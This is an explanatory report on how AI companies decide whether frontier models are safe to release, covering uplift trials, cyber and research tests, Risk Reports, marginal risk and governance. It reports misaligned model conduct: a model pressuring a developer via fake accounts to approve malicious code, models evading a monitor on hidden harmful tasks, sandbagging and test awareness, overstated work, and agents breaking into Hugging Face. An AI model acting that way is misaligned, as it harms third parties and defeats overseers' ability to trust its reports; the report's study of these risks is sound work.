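The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Dividing by the control group's score gives an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Anthropic's analysis of the threat had put the acceptable limit at 2.8 times and the point of significant additional risk at 5 times.

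Opus 4 was therefore under the limit, but not by much. Had the control group averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8, and the average of ten people can easily shift by that much. The fivefold bar has a different problem. When the control group scores 25%, a perfect plan gives a ratio of only 4, so no model could have reached the bar by that route, however dangerous it was. (Anthropic had an alternative for the upper bar, a "raw uplift" of 0.8.)

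Anthropic decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger. This was a reasonable way to treat a small trial, and stricter than its own threshold required. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, which was evidence against the danger. As Anthropic acknowledged, a written plan is a weak stand-in for an attack because it leaves out the materials, persistence and practical skill a real attacker would need.

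### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested beginners' practical skill in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models, which included the Opus 4 series, ran without safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them written procedures or taught them to use the equipment.

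The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how the trial had gone. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

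Suppose 20 in 100 novices would succeed at some task without AI. The table shows how many would succeed with it, for various values of the true multiplier.

| True multiplier | Successes per 100 novices with AI |
|---|---|
| 0.74 (bottom of the interval) | 15 |
| 1 (no effect) | 20 |
| 1.42 (the estimate) | 28 |
| 2 (a doubling) | 40 |
| 2.62 (top of the interval) | 52 |

The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. It includes 2, so the result neither establishes nor rules out that AI at least doubles success. The result also doesn't establish that AI helps, because the interval includes 1, which would mean AI made no difference.

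Some values in the interval are more likely than others, though. Hong and colleagues estimate an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. A rough calculation from their interval, assuming the logarithm of the multiplier follows a bell curve, gives about a one-in-eight chance that the true effect is a doubling or more. A company that would consider a doubling dangerous has to take that chance into account.

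The trial was also too small to test its main measure reliably. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they actually saw, they calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a novice's odds of finishing. The trial's finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Some other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, and more of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

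The same generation of models more than doubled the scores for written plans but produced no clear gain in the laboratory. The two findings are compatible, because a novice with a better plan may still ruin the experiment. Hong and colleagues conclude that tests of knowledge can overstate practical help, but they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Their participants had only four hours of training in using the models, 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work, and the models date from mid-2025.

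### Tests of hacking

Hacking is easier to test than biology, because software can check whether an attack works. ExploitBench, one of the tests in Anthropic's September system card, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy and tries to build a working attack. A program awards up to 16 marks for progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. Partial marks show a model getting closer before it succeeds. Each model makes 410 attempts, five at each flaw under each of two set-ups.

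Mythos 5.1 equalled or beat Claude Mythos 5 across Anthropic's cyber tests and did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of them. Anthropic ran the tests with the safeguards off, so they measure the underlying model rather than the product most customers use. When Fable 5.1's filters detect a cyber request, the system usually sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tests.

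Anthropic's RSP has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which explains how it complies with laws in California and the European Union, has two tiers for them. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known methods of attack but needs people to run a large operation. A Tier 2 model can conduct whole operations alone and invent new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but noted that it was getting closer to Tier 2.

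The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has also examined what models do when given the chance to cause harm. During one of its cyber tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. Anthropic pointed out that the testers had deliberately removed the model's safety restrictions and given it internet access, as Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* reports. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how the product behaves with ordinary customers, but it shows that a test on the live internet can harm people outside the test.

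### Tests of automated research

To apply its threshold for automated research, Anthropic considers whether models could replace its researchers and whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. For the first question, it relies mainly on its own staff, who used Mythos 5.1 in their daily work before release. They found that the model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored important instructions. Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones.

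Anthropic also has a numerical test called CoBench. In it, a model gets the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date and has to find the cause of a fault that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Another model compares the answer with the real cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful in practice.

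To judge the pace of progress, Anthropic combines the results of many tests into one index and tracks how fast it rises. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, against 160.73 for Opus 5 and 159.46 for Mythos 5. The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the three is uncertain. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview raised the trend once, in April, and that progress has since continued at roughly the old rate. The company also keeps internal measures of acceleration, most of them secret, and acknowledges that they lag behind events.

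METR also tested Mythos 5.1 before release. The model did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where it got constant feedback on its progress. It was below expert level on two tasks that required more judgement. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but would noticeably speed up researchers.

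It is hard to measure how much a model speeds up a company's technical staff. When asked, Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. METR suspected that the staff's estimates were too high. No test of a single model triggered Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the research threshold.

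### Government testers

Governments help test models for some dangers because they have knowledge that companies lack. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks under a partnership that began in February 2024. To protect secret information, it gives Anthropic only general results and guidance, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own on Opus 4. It relied partly on analysis by AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic has also worked with CAISI to have experts probe for the more advanced biological threats.

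AISI had tested earlier Claude models before release. Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI but gave similar American organisations access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cited the Financial Times. The first outside users were all vetted American organisations too, according to Dünya.

Anthropic has not confirmed the reasons for its decision about AISI. No public evidence connects the decision to the US government's temporary ban in June on foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, though the ban makes political pressure an obvious suspicion. The British government replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. By 25 September, there were reports that OpenAI might also withhold a new model and that Anthropic had declined for the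 second time in a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The loss matters because AISI had just caught Mythos 5 misbehaving on the live internet. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 focused on AI research, so it did not replace AISI's work on hacking. American government testers may have tested for hacking too, but British officials would have to take those findings on trust. The episode also shows that a company has considerable control over outside testing when it chooses the testers.

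### Tests that models have outgrown

Models quickly saturated most of the public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology, according to Epoch AI. In early 2023 they mostly scored below human experts, and within a few years they scored clearly above them. A test can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities once every new model passes it.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory images as well as text, stayed useful longer than most tests. Experts average 22.1% on it. By May 2025 Anthropic considered it saturated because even its previous model had beaten the experts. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Small differences between models' scores on such a test mean little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs it, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

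Anthropic has also stopped running many of its automated research tests, because recent models exceed the best human scores on them. It plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that evades safety screening, because a good score may not mean that the design would work. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for the company's upper threshold on harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test was saturated and partly because the model was manipulating simulated people.

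As companies rely less on these tests, more of the decision depends on expert panels and staff impressions. Staff who use a model every day may well know more about it than a benchmark can measure. But outsiders can't repeat their observations, and the staff work for the company that wants to release the model.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in use. This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. If a model recognises a virology exam, its score is still valid unless it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. But if a model behaves well because it has recognised a test of its behaviour, the result may be worthless.

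Anthropic looked for both problems in Mythos 5.1. To check for sandbagging, it had another model read 500 transcripts from biology tests and 300 from cyber tests, and none scored above 1 out of 10 for signs of it. Anthropic described this as a light check, and it would probably miss a model that hid its intentions well. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. In one set of tests without written reasoning, it completed hidden harmful tasks 22% of the time without a monitoring model noticing.

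To check whether a model recognised that it was being tested, Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one simulated conversation, a user became heavily dependent on the model over many months, and the model handled it well. Nobody mentioned a test, but the tool's output described the conversation as a graded exercise at several points. In other transcripts, the output suggested that the model had taken an environment to be fake and then done something unauthorised anyway. These readings show that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, but they do not show how common the behaviour is, because they came mostly from an early snapshot and from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged.

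According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models' awareness of being tested. Better training would mean the models have become safer, whereas test awareness would mean the tests have become less informative, and either would produce the same good scores.

### Too little time

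METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. It used its own tests mainly to supplement the benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and interview that Anthropic provided, and it said that its work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold. Deloitte's experts had three days to probe Opus 4 for help with biological weapons. Such short access makes testers more likely to underestimate a new model's capabilities, since they need time to learn how to get the best out of it. Anthropic also has the least experience with a model at release. It acknowledged that its evidence about alignment was somewhat weaker for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, which staff had been using for longer.

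Better evidence often arrives too late to inform a release decision. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Companies are unlikely to hold back every model for a trial that long, so they have to extrapolate from results on older models.

Anthropic sometimes omits the most laborious tests, including trials with people, for a model that it doesn't expect to advance the frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) described the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. By September, Anthropic was calling Opus 5 its "previous frontier" because it scored slightly higher on the company's index than Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with looser safeguards. The difference was well within the margin of error, but a company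 that uses such comparisons to decide which models need full testing can easily choose wrongly.

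## From test results to a judgement that the risk is acceptable

A test measures what a model can do, but the decision to release the model also depends on who will have access to it, how well the safeguards work, and how much danger the company is willing to accept. Suppose testers find that a model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen. The company might still release the model if its filters block nearly all such requests, but someone has to decide what share the filters must block and how sure the company must be that they do.

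### Judging the safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated High must meet this standard before release, and a model rated Critical must also meet it during development. The framework asks staff to list the plausible ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards against each one, and decide how to measure each safeguard and what result would be good enough.

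Staff treat malicious users and misaligned models as separate problems. For malicious users, OpenAI might claim that the model refuses harmful requests and users can't get around the refusals, that the company would catch attackers before they did unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it might claim that the model cannot cause the harm unaided, reliably follows instructions, or has no access to the tools it would need. A strong claim can make up for a weak one. For example, a model that can hack and refuses very little could be acceptable if only twenty vetted security firms can use it, but not if the public can.

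At OpenAI, staff present the claims and evidence in a Safeguards Report, where they also have to assess the residual risk and note any limitations of the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group considers this report together with how capable the model is, how the harm could come about, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI wants any further demands to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

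OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the sections on safeguards for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment. For example, if testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. An attacker who automates 10,000 attempts might still succeed up to 30 times, and the calculation assumes that attackers use the same methods as the testers. Two careful people could disagree about whether this filter sufficiently minimizes the risk, and nothing in the framework would settle the disagreement.

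The position is worse for Critical models because the framework has safeguard standards only for High ones. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. But on 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Less than four weeks later, it rated Astra Critical without having updated the framework. Any Critical standard that OpenAI applied to Astra's safeguards therefore came from outside the framework. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page do not include a new version either.

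For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using its products or by stealing the model. This will probably require safeguards that are hard to "reliably" and "sustainably" jailbreak, meaning to get around with cleverly written requests. On this wording, the argument could still hold despite an occasional jailbreak that the company quickly fixes. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this standard but won't guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

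### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

A system card describes one model, whereas a Risk Report covers the whole company at a particular date. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model it offers to the public and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. The August report therefore includes "Model 2", which had no system card because Anthropic had not released it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Model 2 is more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

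For each threat, Anthropic explains how the harm could happen, presents its evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, describes its protections and how well they work, and assesses the remaining risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists three threats in Anthropic's August report: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), published on ai.rud.is, counts four because it separates known weapons from novel ones.

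Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it, according to ai.rud.is, because models had become too capable for the best tests to measure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products.

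The assessment for known weapons also got worse, because of a problem with a safeguard rather than a more capable model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic discovered that its bioweapon filters had been off for some of its traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The company's earlier argument had therefore relied on a partly false premise. Its reasoning was sound, so finding the mistake required checking whether the filters were on, not just reviewing the argument.

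#### Combining the claims

The argument about a single threat usually lists conditions that must all hold for the threat to cause harm. For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it would have to be capable of serious sabotage, inclined to commit it, and able to get away with it. Evidence against any one of these lowers the risk. In an invented example where each has a 10% chance of being true and the three are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

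Independence is a big assumption, because a model inclined towards sabotage might also hide its abilities from testers and cover its tracks. The evidence for all three claims could then be wrong for the same reason. If the second and third conditions held whenever the first did, the risk would be 1 in 10, a hundred times higher. According to the LessWrong essay, Anthropic has formalised its argument about misalignment but has done less to formalise its arguments about the other threats.

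Anthropic must also assess the overall risk, which is higher than the risk from any single threat because any one of them would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Three independent risks of 1% each, for example, make a combined risk of just under 3%. Ratings like "low" can't be added up in this way, so the overall rating depends on the judgement of the people who write and approve the report.

#### Weighing the benefits

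Anthropic also has to explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. OpenAI's written standard has no such step. Anthropic's approach is more candid, because no company can reduce the risk of a powerful model to zero, and one that accepts some risk should say what benefits it expects.

The benefits of releasing a model are mostly immediate and visible, and some are the company's own revenue, while the risks are uncertain and fall largely on people who had no say in the decision. Anthropic says it wants the benefits to exceed the costs "from the perspective of the world at large", but its own staff make that judgement, and they have no common unit for comparing faster medical research with a small chance of a pandemic.

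#### Redactions and METR's review

Anthropic may remove text from the public version of a Risk Report to comply with the law, protect trade secrets and people's privacy, or avoid publishing something that could help an attacker. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists. In the February report, Anthropic removed an appendix and left only its entry in the table of contents. Anthropic must give the complete report to at least 200 employees.

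Some redactions matter a great deal. METR's figure of 1.97, which Zinner reports, came from the private version of the August report. A reader who knew only the public claim that AI had less than doubled the pace of progress might have assumed the margin was comfortable.

METR's reviewers have had much better access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February report, draws on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In August, the reviewers doubted whether the July models were below the research threshold, but they still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

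These two positions are compatible because the disputed part of the threshold is about the speed of progress. If progress has doubled, the world has less time to prepare for dangerous models, but that does not make the existing models able to cause a catastrophe. METR's tests of the newer Mythos 5.1 give some support to this, since the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. However, METR's agreement covers only automated research, not the ratings for misalignment or weapons.

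Anthropic must arrange an outside review if a report covers models that cross the research threshold and its redactions would stop a reader from judging the conclusions. This rule did not apply in August because Anthropic had decided that its models did not cross the threshold. The rule is awkward because the company's own answer to the disputed question determines whether an outsider has to check it. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

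The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it did not have to. His verdict is moderately positive, assuming the company is not silently leaving out the worst.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the danger a model poses with its safeguards in place. Unlike marginal risk, it doesn't depend on what other companies have released, so the same release can fail a test of absolute risk and pass a test of marginal risk. Suppose a company will not release any model that raises the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack by more than 1 in 1,000. A model that exceeds this limit would fail the absolute test, but it could pass the marginal test if a rival has already released a similar model.

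| Models on sale (invented figures) | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 in 1,000 |
| The company's model only | 5 in 1,000 |
| The rival's model only | 5 in 1,000 |
| Both | 5.5 in 1,000 |

Considered on its own, the company's model raises the chance from 1 to 5 in 1,000, an increase of 4 in 1,000, so the company has to hold it back. But if the rival's model is already on sale, the release raises the chance only from 5 to 5.5 in 1,000, because most people who would misuse the new model could already misuse the rival's. The model passes because the increase is now only 0.5 in 1,000.

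Both calculations are correct, and the marginal one better predicts what the release will change. But the rival can make the same calculation. If either company alone withdrew its model, the chance would fall by only 0.5 in 1,000, but if both did, it would fall by 4.5 in 1,000. Each company can therefore truthfully describe its own contribution as small, even though together they cause most of the danger.

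A company that counts only a model's marginal risks should also count only its marginal benefits. If chemists can already design drugs with a rival's model, a second, equally good model helps them less. Counting all the benefits but only the marginal risks would make almost any release look worthwhile.

Anthropic has to analyse absolute risk for every threat, and it promises to admit when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on a marginal argument, it must also compare its models and protections with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of carrying on, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must approve the report if the marginal argument plays a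 major role. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group always considers the risk from other companies' models, so marginal risk is also part of the company's ordinary decisions.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February, dropped this commitment. Anthropic now has plans of its own, public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding, and promises that depend on what competitors do. The current promises are roughly as follows, where a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated research.

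| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | It delays development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument | It delays as needed until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk |
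| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | It makes a significant effort to match the protection, but need not delay |

Anthropic's promises to delay leave a gap when it doesn't have a lead and its competitors aren't all careful. For example, if three companies have highly capable models and one competitor has poor protections, Anthropic has no obligation to delay, even though this is when unsafe models are most likely to spread. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Because the promises require clear or strong evidence, it is generally free to continue when in doubt.

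In April, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances. Under its current policy, it "would strongly consider" doing so. This allows for caution, but outsiders can't hold a company to a promise to consider something.

The promises became more than hypothetical in November, when Anthropic declared the research threshold met. Since Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 met the threshold by itself, it was still debatable whether the company had a highly capable model. Even if it did, it would have to delay only if it was clearly ahead of everyone else or all its competitors were demonstrably careful.

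### The argument for conditional promises

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective-action problem, in which parties each act sensibly on their own but produce a result that none of them wants. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Kaplan, the chief science officer, has publicly defended the change.

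Anthropic gives several supporting reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity", where inconclusive test results left it with only a weak case. Anthropic also says that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the protections for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The think tank RAND, for example, describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

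Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, because a company that quietly weakens a standard and then announces that it has met it is harder to criticise than one that openly withdraws a promise.

The point about impossible protections is the weakest of these reasons. If nobody can protect a model well enough, that is a very good reason not to build it yet, and Anthropic made its original promise for exactly that case. The argument works only if others would build the model anyway, and less safely. That could well be true, but it depends on how close the competitors are, whether a pause would persuade any of them to slow down, and how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen",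 although it thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Companies can also pause alone for a while, rather than either carry on or give up the frontier. A Greek press report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), mentions that OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, to its competitive disadvantage, and that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks. Short pauses like these don't show that a company could stop for a year without losing its place at the frontier.

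### When every company can cite the others

OpenAI has had its own clause about competitors since April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

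The public announcement is valuable because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had lowered its standard. The other conditions restrict OpenAI less than they seem to. Suppose a rival's filters stop half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 99%. OpenAI could go down to 60% and still be more protective. It could also argue that the overall risk had hardly changed, since attackers would already be using the rival's model, and this condition becomes easier to meet the more reckless the rival is.

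OpenAI's clause lets it relax an existing requirement if a competitor behaves badly, whereas Anthropic's clause adds a requirement to delay if Anthropic is well ahead or if its competitors behave well.

The common objection to both is that every company can cite the others. In the invented example above, the company and its rival each cite the other, and both have their facts right. Anthropic saw this danger in 2023, when it left other companies' models out of its baseline. The logic is the same today, but Anthropic has changed its estimate of what it can achieve alone.

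Still, conditional promises can reduce risk more than a company can by acting alone. If both companies in the example promised to withdraw their models provided the other did too, and each could verify the other's withdrawal, the chance of an attack would fall from 5.5 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. A company acting alone could lower it only to 5 in 1,000. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a step towards that kind of agreement, but it applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful, so one careless competitor is enough to void it. It also depends on companies being able to inspect each other's safeguards, which they keep largely secret.

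Both companies now want someone else to solve this problem. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to exceed a set level of ability, and careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage, according to InfoCom. OpenAI left open how the standards would be enforced.

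### Safety cases

Both proposals require companies to show that a model is safe enough, which is the purpose of a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it for AI companies, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

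A safety case starts with a claim about a particular use, such as "offering this model to the public will not significantly help novices make a biological weapon". The writer divides the claim into smaller ones, for example that the filters catch dangerous requests, that users cannot easily get around them, and that thieves cannot copy the model. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, and the writer must also explain why together they are enough to support the main one. A Risk Report has many of the same elements. Anthropic adopted separate reports on capabilities and safeguards in October 2024, drawing on safety-case methods. OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports followed Anthropic's.

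On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying the idea earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such a run can be dangerous before anyone decides to release the model, as OpenAI learned in July when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

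The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include cleaning up training data, penalising models that cheat in their training environments, and attacking the company's isolated test systems to find weaknesses. They do not cover internal or external deployment, so a company could follow all of them and still have no argument for releasing the finished model.

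OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Aircraft engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break and check their work against decades of accident records. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model will behave. Each new generation can also have abilities the last one lacked, so evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one.

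A good safety case is still useful because the company has to write down its assumptions, so a critic can challenge a particular step instead of arguing about whether the company is trustworthy. It can also show that a conclusion follows if certain facts are true, and staff can then keep checking those facts after release. If Anthropic's argument about biological weapons had listed "the filters run on all traffic" as a premise that someone had to verify every week, the company might have noticed before 2026 that it was false.

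A safety case cannot rule out a danger that its writers did not think of, or make weak evidence strong. A safety case for Mythos 5.1 would still have to rely on a crop-disease exercise with five teams. Safety cases also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Two people could agree that a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe but disagree about whether anyone has the right to take that chance. A company also has an incentive to collect evidence for the conclusion it wants, so the "case for risk" that Anthropic promises to investigate in its Risk Reports is as important as the case for safety.

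Another difficulty is that an AI model, unlike an aircraft, may help write the argument that its own risk is acceptable. Anthropic warns that by the time models meet its threshold for automated research, they might do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might also be very good at deception. It recommends that developers then carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

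## Who approves a release at each company

At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the final decision on an ordinary release. OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, decides after hearing from a group of senior staff. Anthropic's chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer. Each company has people above management who can intervene, but an ordinary release doesn't need their approval.

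The table shows who does what at six companies. The OpenAI row is based on the April 2025 Preparedness Framework and the company's statements about its board. The Anthropic rows are based on version 3.4 of the RSP, and the other rows are based on frameworks from 2025.

| Company | Prepares the case | Recommends | Decides | Can overrule or block | Is only informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, from no specified team | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release | Employees who ask for a summary |
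| Anthropic, ordinary case | Internal specialists | Nobody formally, though colleagues and usually outsiders comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody under the RSP itself | Board, Long-Term Benefit Trust and staff |
| Anthropic, if marginal risk plays a major role | Internal specialists | As above | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with the approval of the board and the Trust | Board or Trust, by withholding approval | Staff |
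| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Not specified | An "appropriate" governance body | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines | A "leadership team" | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | The same staff | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Not specified | Not specified |
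| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and, if the model needs special protections, a Safeguards Report. Everyone who later approves the model relies on these reports, but the framework doesn't specify which team writes them, and there is some doubt about who does so now. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI says the team still exists.

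The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI. Under OpenAI's framework, the group approves the threat models and settles any doubt about whether the framework covers a model. It can also ask for more expensive tests or consult independent experts. It then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. If a severe risk develops suddenly, the group can review a report urgently, and the chair contacts the leadership about an immediate response.

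OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew, and the chair is expected to rotate. New members may notice things that their predecessors had stopped noticing, but the leadership can also remove a persistent critic by not renewing their term.

The group can't block a release, even by refusing to make a recommendation, because the leadership can decide without it. If the group finds that a model's filters are too weak and recommends giving access only to vetted customers, the chief executive can still accept the remaining risk and offer the model to everyone. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so it would have a record of the disagreement, and employees could request a summary. But the framework doesn't require the chief executive to tell the board's committee about the disagreement before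 the launch.

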